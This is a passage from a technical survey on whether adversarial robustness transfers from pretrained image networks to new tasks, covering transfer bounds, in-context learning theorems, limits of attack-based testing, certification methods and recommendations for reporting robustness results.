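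Here 𝓗 is the set of extractors that training can choose from, and 𝓕 and 𝓕₀ are the sets of source heads and downstream heads. C measures how flexible each set is, and therefore how much data it takes to choose well from it. The constants ν and κ describe how closely the tasks are related.

The term with C(𝓗) accounts for the error from learning the extractor, usually by far the most flexible part of the network. All nT source inputs help reduce it. The term with C(𝓕) accounts for the error from learning the source heads. Each head is learned from only its own n inputs, so adding more tasks does not reduce this term. The second square root accounts for the error from learning the new head and depends on the m downstream inputs.

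Training the whole network adversarially on the downstream task alone would put d·C(𝓗)/m under the root. If the downstream task has 500 images and the source tasks have 500,000 in total, sharing the extractor makes its term under the root 1,000 times smaller. This lowers the bound on this part of the risk by a factor of about 32, before the division by ν.

The factors d and k appear because the bound covers robust loss, and a comparable bound for clean loss lacks them. Taking the worst attack on an input with d values multiplies the source part of the bound by roughly √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR image. The part for the head is multiplied by roughly √k, or about 23, because the attack affects the head only through the k features.

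Watkins and colleagues also prove a faster rate for smooth, nonnegative losses. If some network in the chosen set has zero loss under attack on every task, the square roots in the bound disappear, and halving the bound takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much. The robust image classifiers that Shafahi and colleagues tested all have losses well above zero under attack.

### How closely the tasks must be related

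The constants ν and κ come from a condition on every extractor h′ in 𝓗. Let h* be the ideal shared extractor. The extra loss of h′ is the increase in loss under attack when h′ replaces h*, with the best heads for each. The condition is

$$\text{extra downstream loss of }h'\;\le\;\frac{1}{\nu}\big(\text{average extra source loss of }h'\big)+\kappa$$

Watkins and colleagues write κ as ε, but their ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget. When ν is large and κ is small, any extractor that does well on the source tasks must also do well on the new one.

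The three-coordinate example shows how the condition can fail. The ideal extractor outputs x₁ and x₃, while the fragile extractor outputs x₁ and x₃ + 10x₂. For simplicity, the loss here is the share of errors. If the only source task is to predict the sign of x₁, the fragile extractor has no extra source loss. On the downstream task of predicting the sign of x₃, its extra loss is at least 0.5. Because the extra source loss is zero, changing ν cannot offset the downstream loss. κ must therefore be at least 0.5, and the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

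Suppose we add a source task whose label is the sign of x₃. The fragile extractor's average extra source loss is then half its extra downstream loss, so ν = 1/2 and κ = 0 satisfy the condition for this extractor. If only one of ten source tasks depends on x₃, ν falls to 1/10, and the source part of the bound becomes ten times as large. More source tasks therefore help only if enough of them penalise the weaknesses that matter for the new task.

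A developer cannot determine ν and κ from a trained network, because the condition refers to an unknown ideal extractor and to every possible alternative. The theorem also assumes that all the tasks share the same input distribution and differ only in their labels. Nern and colleagues' synthetic shapes roughly fit this assumption, since the same images can be used to predict orientation, size and position, but CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 do not, because their images show different things.

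Watkins and colleagues allow many kinds of attack, provided that the changes to the input are bounded and leave it valid. But a developer cannot use their result to predict robust accuracy, because it is a rate with unspecified constants and assumes that both stages of training find the lowest possible adversarial loss on their data.

### Adapting through clean demonstrations

In-context learning does not require generating attacks on the new task. The labelled examples in the input, called demonstrations, are clean, so any robustness must come from pretraining.

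*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) analyses a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Attention compares the query with each demonstration. An ordinary transformer then uses the softmax function to turn these comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention omits softmax, which makes the network much easier to analyse.

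In the pretraining tasks that Kumano and colleagues study, the label is +1 or −1. One of the d input values equals the label, and each of the others has the label's sign and a random size between 0 and λ. The tasks differ only in which position holds the value that equals the label. Kumano and colleagues find the exact weights that minimise the pretraining loss at certain budgets. After ordinary pretraining, the network in effect adds up all the query's values, whereas after adversarial pretraining it weights each value according to how strongly the value in that position agrees with the labels in the demonstrations.

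In an example with 100 values and λ = 0.1, a query labeled +1 has one strong value of 1 and 99 others that average 0.05, so all 100 sum to about 5.95. An attacker who lowers every value by 0.15 reduces this sum by 15, which flips a prediction based on the sum. The adversarially pretrained network instead gives the strong value a weight of about 1 and the others about 0.05, up to a common factor. Its clean score is 1 + 99 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1.25. The same attack lowers this score by 0.15 × 5.95, or about 0.89, so it stays positive and the prediction is still correct.

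The downstream tasks may have several strong values, weak values of a different size and irrelevant values that predict nothing. Let α be the typical strength of a strong value and β that of a weak one, and let the L∞ budget be close to β. Without irrelevant values, and up to constant factors, the ordinary network becomes vulnerable once the number of weak values per strong value reaches α/β, while the adversarially pretrained network stays robust until that number reaches (α/β)². With α = 160 and β = 8 on the scale of 255, these thresholds are 20 and 400.

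These results concern the expected robust margin, which is the label times the network's score under the worst attack, averaged over the inputs of the tasks. A positive average does not guarantee high robust accuracy. If the margin is +10 on a fifth of the inputs and −1 on the rest, the average is +1.2, but robust accuracy is 20%.

When inputs contain many weak values, the limits of a single-layer transformer can also make it fail on tasks that another classifier could solve robustly. On the pretraining tasks, a classifier that returns the sign of the query's largest value in magnitude withstands every budget below 0.5. But above a certain budget, adversarial pretraining sets all the transformer's weights to zero, so it gives no answer. With λ = 0.1, this budget is about 0.76 for 100 input values but only 0.08 for 10,000.

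Kumano and colleagues also tested the two kinds of pretrained network on image datasets, using every pair of classes as a separate task. The L∞ budget was 0.1 (about 25/255) for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.15 (about 38/255) for Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset | Ordinary pretraining: clean, robust accuracy | Adversarial pretraining: clean, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94%, 4% | 93%, 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91%, 20% | 89%, 62% |
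| CIFAR-10 | 68%, 21% | 64%, 34% |

A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 50% on a pair of equally common classes, with or without an attack. The robustness on MNIST is substantial by comparison. On CIFAR-10, adversarial pretraining helped, but the network still scored below 50% under attack.

### Tasks that are rotations of each other

In later work, Kumano studies transformers with many layers and bounds the error under attack itself. An input x with label y comes from

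$$x = y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The vector a has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which are the same for every task. The matrix U is a random rotation or reflection that stays fixed within a task. It mixes all the input values together, which is different from rotating an image. In effect, every task contains the same two clouds of points, oriented differently. The transformer is not given U and has to infer what it needs from the demonstrations.

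The attacker has an L2 budget of ε, which must be smaller than the length of μ because a larger budget would let the attacker cancel the difference between the class averages. Rotation doesn't change L2 lengths, so the attacker is equally powerful in every task. An L∞ budget would allow larger changes in some directions than in others, and the proof does not cover it.

Kumano compares the transformer with the robust Bayes error, which here has an exact formula. Undo the rotation and consider a classifier that multiplies a by a vector of weights h and takes the sign of the result. Its error under attack is

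$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{\mu\cdot h-\varepsilon\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma h}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average score in favour of the correct label is μ·h. An attacker can lower it by at most ε times the length of h, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the score. The best weights are

$$h_\tau=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{with }\tau\ge0\text{ such that}\quad \tau\,\|h_\tau\|_2=\varepsilon$$

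These weights achieve the robust Bayes error, so no classifier can do better on the task under attack. Without an attacker, τ is zero and the weights are Σ⁻¹μ. As the attacker's budget grows, τ grows and the classifier relies less on coordinates that are precise but weak.

### An example with two variances

Suppose a has two independent coordinates, with means 3 and 1 and variances 2 and 1/8, so the first has a stronger signal but is much noisier. With a budget of 1, τ is 0.5, and the best weights under attack are 3/2.5 = 1.2 and 1/0.625 = 1.6.

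| Weights on the two coordinates | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack: (1.5, 8) | 0.02% | 10.9% |
| Same direction as the mean: (3, 1) | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Best under attack: (1.2, 1.6) | 0.2% | 3.7% |

The best clean classifier relies heavily on the second coordinate because that coordinate is very precise. But an attacker can cancel almost all of its signal, so the robust classifier relies on it much less.

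Kumano measures this kind of complexity by r, the number of distinct variances along the principal directions of Σ in which the mean has a nonzero component. In the example, r is 2. If both variances were equal, r would be 1, and the clean and robust weights would both point along the mean. r would also be 1 if the second coordinate had a mean of zero and so carried no information.

The number r also determines how many layers the transformer needs in Kumano's proof. The first layer multiplies each demonstration by its label and averages the products. With many demonstrations, this average recovers the task's mean, which by itself gives the classifier with weights (3, 1). The first layer also adjusts the label stored with each demonstration. When the second layer averages again using the adjusted labels, the result also contains the mean multiplied by the covariance.

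In the example, this new vector is Σμ = (6, 0.125), and the best weights are exactly 1.68μ − 0.64Σμ = (1.2, 1.6). Each further layer adds another power of Σ to the mixture, and r layers are enough to express the best weights for any mean and covariance. The theorems therefore require the number of layers L to be at least r. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since a shallower network may come very close to the best weights.

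### Adversarial and ordinary pretraining

When L ≥ r, the main theorem limits how far an adversarially pretrained transformer can fall short of the best classifier on any task in the family. With high probability,

$$\text{error under attack}-\text{robust Bayes error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

Here T is the number of pretraining tasks and N is the number of demonstrations per task. Quadrupling T halves the first term, and doubling N halves the second. Increasing one does not make up for a shortage of the other. The network learns the common mean and covariance, and how to deal with an attacker, from the pretraining tasks, but it needs the demonstrations to identify the rotation of the current task.

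The result holds for every rotation U. A new random rotation almost certainly differs from all those in pretraining, so memorising earlier tasks cannot explain the robustness. This is robustness transfer in the strict sense, because the demonstrations are clean and the weights stay fixed.

The same work shows that even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, an ordinarily pretrained transformer stays above the robust Bayes error by a fixed amount whenever r is at least 2 and the attacker has a positive budget. It learns the best weights for clean data perfectly, but these point in the wrong direction for resisting an attack. In the example with two variances, its error under attack would stay at 10.9%, compared with 3.7% for the best classifier. When r is 1, the best clean weights and the best robust weights give the same predictions, so ordinary pretraining also transfers the best possible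 robustness.

The main theorem applies to weights that minimise the adversarial loss over the pretraining tasks, but training may not find such weights. Kumano proves a result about training only for two layers and r of at most 2. In that result, training changes only one matrix in the last layer. This makes the loss convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The bound then gains a third term, 1/s, where s is the length of training, and requires the trained weights to stay within a fixed range.

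### What robustness costs

The adversarially pretrained transformer gains robustness but loses some clean accuracy. When r is at least 2, its clean error stays above the lowest possible clean error by a fixed amount, however many tasks and demonstrations it has. In the example the loss is small, with an error rate of 0.2% instead of 0.02%. The loss occurs because ordinary and adversarial pretraining have different optimal solutions, and one fixed set of weights cannot give both.

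Robust predictions can also require many more demonstrations. Kumano considers inputs with d values, where the length of μ grows like √d, the variances stay within fixed limits, and the attacker's budget is smaller than the length of μ by a roughly constant amount. To come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, a transformer needs only one demonstration if there is no attacker, but on the order of √d if there is.

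When d = 10,000, the variances are 1 and the mean has length 100, a single demonstration contains noise about as long as the mean and almost perpendicular to it, so it points about 45 degrees away from the right direction. The clean score along the demonstration's direction averages 71 standard deviations, so a clean query almost certainly gets the right label. But an attacker with a budget of 98 can lower the score by 98, which almost always makes the prediction wrong.

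Averaging 100 demonstrations (√d here) gives a direction within about 6 degrees of the mean. The average score rises to 99.5, the attack reduces it to 1.5 standard deviations, and the error under attack is about 7%. The robust Bayes error is about 2%, because even a classifier that uses the true mean has an average score of only 2 standard deviations after the attack.

The √d penalty therefore depends on an attacker who can cancel nearly all of the signal. If the attacker's budget were 50 in the same example, even one demonstration would leave about 21 standard deviations. The theorem identifies a real difficulty, but it does not apply to every robust prediction in high dimensions.

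### Tests on synthetic tasks

Kumano first tested the theory on tasks from the Gaussian family, with 100 input values, r = 10 and an L2 budget of 0.8. The networks had ten layers and were pretrained on 1,000 tasks. A linear transformer's score is a linear function of the query, so the worst attack has an exact formula, and a weak attack cannot have inflated the robust accuracies below.

| Demonstrations per task | Ordinary pretraining: clean, robust accuracy | Adversarial pretraining: clean, robust accuracy |
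|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6%, 63.5% | 84.8%, 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0%, 45.1% | 93.6%, 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4%, 45.1% | 94.0%, 77.6% |

For this distribution, the formula for the robust Bayes error puts the maximum robust accuracy at about 77.8%. The adversarially pretrained network almost reached this with 1,000 demonstrations. More demonstrations made the ordinary network more accurate on clean queries but generally less robust. This makes sense if the added demonstrations bring the network closer to the best clean weights, which have a robust accuracy of only about 5% by the same formula. The ordinary network's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points in the last row.

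With 40,000 pretraining tasks and 100,000 demonstrations, the ten-layer network essentially reached the robust Bayes error. A two-layer network came close, even though r was 10. The ten-layer network's weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the best weights, so it had learned the rule in the theorem rather than a different rule with similar error.

Kumano built knowledge of the family into the training by giving each layer only four trainable numbers, arranged in a pattern that treats all rotations alike. The experiment confirms that training can find good values for these numbers, but it does not show that an unrestricted transformer would learn the symmetry.

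### Tests on new image classes

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax attention on photographs, although the theorem covers neither these networks nor the images. Pretraining, validation and testing used separate classes. For Tiny ImageNet, pretraining used 180 classes, and validation and testing used ten each. For Caltech-256, pretraining used 236 classes.

In each task, the transformer received 50 clean demonstrations of each of two classes and then had to classify a query. Testing covered all 45 pairs of the ten test classes. Principal component analysis first compressed each image to 512 numbers, keeping the combinations of pixel values that vary most across the pretraining images, so the transformer's features did not come from a pretrained image network.

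The attacker changed the query's 512 numbers within an L2 budget of about 2.26. The compression cannot increase the L2 length of a pixel change, so robustness to changes in these numbers implies robustness to pixel changes within the same budget. Spread evenly over a Tiny ImageNet image, this budget would change each pixel value by about 5 on the scale of 255. Kumano ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks for 100 steps each and left out the other two because they did not suit this set-up.

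| Dataset | Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The figures are averages over five runs, each with a different split of the classes. Adversarial pretraining clearly improved robustness on classes absent from pretraining, without downstream attacks or changes to the weights. On Tiny ImageNet, however, clean accuracy fell by about ten points, and robust accuracy is less than three points above the 50% that a constant answer would achieve. The result on Caltech-256 is more convincing because clean accuracy fell less and robust accuracy is more than twelve points above 50%.

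Unlike the synthetic results, these robust accuracies were measured against particular attacks. Kumano also started the adversarial runs from the ordinarily pretrained networks, so the adversarially pretrained networks had more training in total. The extra training probably doesn't explain gaps of 25 and 39 points, but it means the networks differ in the amount of pretraining as well as the type.

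### A family fixed in advance

Kumano's theorem covers tasks that the network has never seen, but only if they come from a family whose mean and covariance were already present in pretraining. In the two-variance example, the two-layer network combines μ and Σμ in fixed proportions that are right for variances of 2 and 1/8. If a new task has the same mean but a first variance of 4, Σμ becomes (12, 0.125), and the same proportions give weights of −2.64 and 1.6. The negative weight makes the stronger coordinate count toward the wrong label, and the network would misclassify about 88% of clean inputs. A different network might handle the change better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

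All the tasks in the family are also equally difficult, because rotation does not affect the robust Bayes error. Real downstream tasks differ greatly in difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues' results for letters and foods suggest. Even a network that reached the robust Bayes error on every task might have high robust accuracy on one and low on another.

Unlike Kumano, the earlier single-layer analysis allows downstream tasks to differ from the pretraining tasks in the number and strength of their features, and it doesn't require the features to be Gaussian. But it assumes that informative features have only two levels of strength, restricts their covariance, and bounds only the expected margin. Kumano allows any covariance and reaches the best possible error, but only within a single family of tasks, so neither result is a special case of the other.

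Both proofs need linear attention. With softmax attention, the network's score is no longer a linear function of the query, so the worst attack has no simple formula, and the weights do not reduce to sums of μ, Σμ and higher powers. The photograph experiments suggest that some of the benefit remains, but they do not extend the proofs.

Both analyses also assume that the attacker leaves the demonstrations alone, so their guarantees do not cover altered demonstrations. In practice, someone who can alter the query may be able to alter the demonstrations too. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2025) reports that an attacker who manipulates the prompt can make a transformer produce a chosen output, both in linear transformers and in transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early large language model. Adversarial training during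 pretraining or fine-tuning made such attacks much harder.

Kumano writes that it is still unknown whether adversarially pretrained models are useful at the scale of modern foundation models. The largest networks in these experiments have six layers and sort small images into two classes. Pretraining a foundation model adversarially would be far more expensive, and no one has shown that its later tasks would share the structure the proofs require.

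## What attack tests establish and what they leave unproved

The theorems on robustness transfer cover narrow families of tasks or require a measurement on the downstream task. For ordinary deep networks, most of the evidence comes from attacking an adapted network and counting the images it still classifies correctly. This count can overstate robustness, and it applies only to the tasks tested.

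### Failed attacks and true robustness

An attack is a search. If it finds a harmful perturbation, the network is not robust on that image. If it finds none, there may still be one elsewhere within the budget. Certificates approach the same quantity from the other side, because a certificate may fail to cover an image on which the network is in fact robust. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes the two sides in terms of the loss: an attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss within the budget, and a verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, gives an upper bound. For accuracy, the order is reversed:

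$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a network classifies 60 of 100 test images correctly under attack, and certificates cover 25 of those 60. Its true robust accuracy on the 100 images is between 25% and 60%. That range can narrow if a stronger attack lowers the upper bound or a better proof method raises the lower bound.

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) write in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* that defences without proofs "were frequently broken", citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020). Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) likewise write in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that many defences fell to stronger attacks or to attacks adapted to the defence. A defence can defeat a standard attack just by making the gradient useless,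 as happened when Shafahi and colleagues added layers to the head of an ordinary network.

AutoAttack reduced this problem by giving everyone the same demanding test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a version with four attacks, 100 iterations and five restarts, where each restart repeats the search from a new starting point. Researchers who propose a defence no longer choose the attack's settings, so they cannot make the defence look strong by tuning the attack badly. The choice of attack can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues' robust accuracies, for example, were much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

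Withstanding AutoAttack's four attacks does not prove that a network is robust. AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, while a real attacker can study the system and design an attack for it. This matters most for defences with unusual parts, such as a rule that chooses between several encoders. AutoAttack gives much stronger evidence of robustness for a plain adversarially trained network. However, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) warns that such networks too often do worse against stronger or adaptive attacks.

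### From tested tasks to untested ones

Even a perfect attack would give the true robust accuracy on only one downstream task, and a developer may want to use the same extractor for others. Under attack, Nern and colleagues' robust ImageNet network kept most of its accuracy on photographs of scenes but none on pictures of clothing, so testing it only on scenes would have been very misleading.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that tests on ImageNet can predict a network's robustness after a linear head is trained for another dataset. It compares networks pretrained without labels and finds that their robustness on ImageNet correlates highly with their robustness on the downstream datasets. For one network, MoCo v3, a universal perturbation lowered performance by 36% on ImageNet and 43% on the downstream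 datasets.

Such a correlation is useful for choosing between encoders. It is weaker evidence of how robust the chosen encoder will be on a particular task, because encoders can keep the same ranking while all of them lose most of their robustness. The correlation also may not hold on a new dataset that differs from those in the study.

### A task that no classifier can solve robustly

No amount of testing or better training could justify promising high robust accuracy on every downstream task. For example, a task might have two equally common classes and one input coordinate that is 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1. The other coordinates, u, have the same distribution in both classes, so they give no information about the label. A classifier that predicts the class from the sign of the informative coordinate has 100% clean accuracy.

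Now let an attacker change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The attacker can set the informative coordinate to 0 in both classes and leave u alone. Whatever classifier f someone builds, it gives one answer to the input (0, u), and that answer is wrong for one of the two classes. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12\,P\big(f(0,u)=+1\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(f(0,u)=-1\big)=\tfrac12$$

The robust Bayes error is 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves. This limit depends on both the task and the attack budget. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker cannot change the sign of the coordinate, so a simple classifier based on that sign is right on every attacked input.

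In the three-coordinate counterexample, the transferred features also limit every head to 50% robust accuracy. Transfer fails there even though the task is solvable, since a classifier that uses the right coordinate directly would withstand every attack. A better extractor would therefore help. In the ±0.1 task, only a smaller attack budget or a more informative input would help.

A robust accuracy of 50% on the new task could mean that the task can't be solved more robustly or that the transferred network has fallen short. Adversarially training a network directly on the new task can help to distinguish the two. If that network is much more robust than the transferred one, the task can be solved at least that robustly, and the transferred network has fallen short. If both do badly, either explanation is still possible, because the direct training may have failed too. Hanneke and Shaeiri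 cite a 2019 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro that minimising the robust error on the training examples, a formal version of adversarial training, can fail even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. Better evidence that the task can't be solved robustly would be many pairs of images with different labels that lie less than twice the perturbation budget apart.

Theorems about robust learning allow for unsolvable tasks by comparing the learner with the best classifier in a chosen set. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that coming within η of that classifier's robust error takes no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. On the order of d/η² examples are enough, plus a term for the desired confidence, where d measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. This holds whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make, as long as the learner knows which changes are allowed.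 But in the ±0.1 task the best robust error is 50%, so the theorem guarantees only an error close to 50%. It also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the later inputs, so it does not cover a task from which the learner has no data.

### What certificates add

A certificate is a proof that no harmful perturbation exists, rather than a search for one. Exact verification is usually impractical because the time that complete verifiers need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster verifiers instead compute a range of possible outputs. Interval bound propagation, the fastest method, passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network layer by layer. If two neurons both output the same x between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2.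 Such errors build up over many layers. According to De Palma, verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, so a developer who freezes a robust ImageNet network and adds a new head usually cannot get a certificate this way.

Randomised smoothing avoids the analysis of the network by changing how it makes predictions. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common label. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the vote cannot change under any L2 perturbation smaller than

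$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.32. With 99% and 1%, it is 0.58. The user has to estimate the probabilities, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. With 100,000 noisy copies and a permitted error chance of 0.1%, R cannot exceed about 0.95 even if every copy gets the same label. The certificate applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, and the network must recognise noisy images for the vote to be any good. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes this as the main obstacle to smoothing an existing network, and adapts large networks to noise by fine-tuning only a small share of their weights.

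Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how far any perturbation can move the output. The spectral norm of a linear layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and common activation functions do not stretch distances at all. For an extractor g with layers T₁ to T_n, this gives

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\|T_1\|_s\,\|T_2\|_s\cdots\|T_n\|_s\;\|\delta\|_2$$

Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a vector gives an upper limit on feature sensitivity, which can replace the estimated sensitivity in the margin criterion. If the product is 4 and an image's features are 1.2 away from the nearest class boundary, no L2 perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change the prediction. Unlike a measured sensitivity, this limit holds for every input, including images from new tasks. But it is often very loose. Ten layers that each stretch vectors by at most 1.5 give a product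 of about 58, even though there may be no perturbation that every layer stretches by the full amount. Keeping the product small also restricts what the network can learn, and stable features are of little use if they place the new classes close together.

### Certificates for new tasks

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) certifies new classifiers built on someone else's frozen encoder. The client trains a small classifier on the encoder's features and computes how far an image's features can move without changing the label. The encoder's owner then uses binary search to find the largest L2 radius around the image for which layer-by-layer bounds prove that the features stay within that distance.

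They also propose pretraining encoders with a penalty on the product of spectral norms. The table gives the average certified radius after supervised pretraining on Tiny ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Adversarial | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
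| With spectral-norm penalty | 0.174 | 0.268 | 0.100 |

Adversarial pretraining added little to the robustness that the method could prove. The features may still be robust, since the limits for such networks are loose, but the result shows that measured and proven robustness can differ widely. The best proven radii are also small. A perturbation of length 0.174, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by less than 1 on the scale of 255.

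The certificates also depend strongly on the downstream task. Qu and colleagues pretrained an encoder with the penalty on unlabelled STL-10 images. The average radius was then 0.272 on SVHN, 0.139 on CIFAR-10 and 0.027 on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The product of spectral norms is the same for all three, so the tenfold difference must come from the images, the new heads and the difficulty of the tasks.

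In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding noise during pretraining is enough to obtain certificates on a new task. They pretrained ResNet-152 networks on small ImageNet images and adapted them to CIFAR-10 with clean images only. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least 0.25.

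| Noise in pretraining | Weights retrained | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Head only | 94.3% | 10.1% |
| None | All | 97.8% | 10.1% |
| One level (σ = 0.25) | Head only | 84.8% | 65.9% |
| One level (σ = 0.25) | All | 94.4% | 21.6% |
| Several levels and clean images | Head only | 96.0% | 67.3% |
| Several levels and clean images | All | 98.0% | 71.4% |

Without noise in pretraining, certified accuracy was no better than guessing. When pretraining used one noise level, full fine-tuning removed most of the certified accuracy that frozen features had kept, much as Shafahi and colleagues found for accuracy under attack. When pretraining mixed noisy and clean images, full fine-tuning removed none of it. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gap between pretraining and fine-tuning, since the network already handles clean images well and needs less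 change to fit them.

The last row gives two accuracies for the same network, run in two ways. Its clean accuracy, measured on images without noise, is 98.0%. The smoothed classifier, the only one with certificates, labels 85.5% of unattacked images correctly.

The type of normalisation also made a large difference. Batch normalisation rescales features using statistics from many images, and these statistics change when fine-tuning leaves out the noisy images. Certified accuracy after full fine-tuning was 12.3% with batch normalisation, compared with 66.3% to 71.4% for three methods that use each image's own statistics. Qiu and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that replacing batch normalisation is enough to transfer robustness without freezing the features. In their own table, the network with one noise level also did not use batch normalisation, yet it fell to 21.6%. Batch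 normalisation might still explain part of the robustness that other studies lost in fine-tuning, and an experiment with adversarially trained networks could test this.

### Certified robustness passed between networks

Much of the work on "certified robustness transfer" moves robustness from one network to another on the same task. Vaishnavi and colleagues train a student network to match a certifiably robust teacher's outputs on noisy images. If the teacher's average probability for the correct class is 0.90 and the student's is within 0.05 of that, the student's is at least 0.85, and smoothing relies on this probability being high. On CIFAR-10, students had average certified radii between 0.554 and 0.564, slightly above the teacher's 0.550, and training was about eight times faster than with a leading method. On ImageNet, the three students matched their smaller teachers but fell well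 short of networks trained directly (for example, 0.684 against 0.820).

*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) proves that a student is at least as robust as its teacher, but only if it matches the teacher's outputs and input gradients perfectly and the networks meet further idealised conditions. Later methods use a teacher whose robustness nobody can certify. De Palma trains a student to match the features of an adversarially trained teacher, and uses interval bounds to keep the student easy to verify. Melis and colleagues match the teacher's outputs instead, and report certified accuracy up to 5.40 points higher than with feature matching. Both teachers learn the same task as their students, so these results do not show that certified robustness carries over to new classes.

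A certificate does not transfer from one network or task to another. It proves only that a finished classifier's label for a particular image will not change within a stated radius. An encoder's training may make a new classifier built on it easier to certify, but the user still has to compute a new certificate for each image. That calculation needs either the new head's margins or the votes on noisy images, and neither exists until someone has chosen a downstream task.

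### When strong attacks are enough

A developer who knows the downstream task may not need a general theorem. They can adapt the network, attack the result as strongly as possible, and decide whether it is robust enough for its purpose. This measures robustness on images from the task itself and works at perturbation budgets where certificates are often unavailable. It also takes much less computation than some certificates. Qu and colleagues needed about 73 seconds per image to smooth a complete classifier with 100,000 noisy copies. If an occasional error is tolerable and other checks exist, carefully testing each adapted model may well be enough.

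The argument is weaker when an error would do serious harm and a capable attacker has time to look for one. It also assumes that someone can test every adapted model. Kumano suggests that large organisations could pretrain a model adversarially and recover the cost by licensing it. Such an organisation cannot test the classifiers its customers will build, but the customers can test them once they are built. With in-context learning, even the user may have no chance to test, because each new set of demonstrations defines a new task just before the model answers. Testing a sample of tasks then helps only if later tasks resemble the sample, which the task-family guarantees explicitly require.

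### What a transfer test should report

A single robust accuracy can reflect the features, the head, the difficulty of the task or a weak attack. A test of robustness transfer can separate these if it reports the following:

- Clean accuracy and accuracy under strong attacks on the complete downstream network, with the norm, budget, pixel scale, image size, number of steps and number of restarts. AutoAttack is a sensible minimum, and a system with unusual parts needs an attack designed for it. Attacks prepared only on the public encoder, like those of Lei and colleagues, test a weaker threat.
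- The data used for adaptation, and whether it included adversarial or noisy examples.
- The same results for an ordinary source network and for a network adversarially trained on the downstream task. The first shows how much the robust source contributed, and the second gives an idea of what the task allows.
- Several distances between source and downstream task, such as new classes from the same collection, another set of photographs, and a different kind of image. Repeating a random split of the classes would show how much the result depends on one choice.
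- Feature sensitivity on the downstream images before and after adaptation, measured with a strong attack, together with the head's margins and weights.

Robustness results should include the image size, because resizing changes what a perturbation budget means. When Qu and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64×64 pixels and had the same encoder shrink them again, the average certified radius rose from 0.138 to 0.303.

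Testing at several perturbation budgets is more informative than testing at one. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* proposes "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. Suppose two networks both have 90% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy at a budget of 8. If the first loses accuracy steadily, its expected robustness is 60%. If the second falls to 30% by a budget of 1 and stays there, its expected robustness is only about 34%. The full curve of accuracy against budget is even more informative, because it would show whether fine-tuning has removed a network's robustness or only reduced the range of perturbations it withstands.
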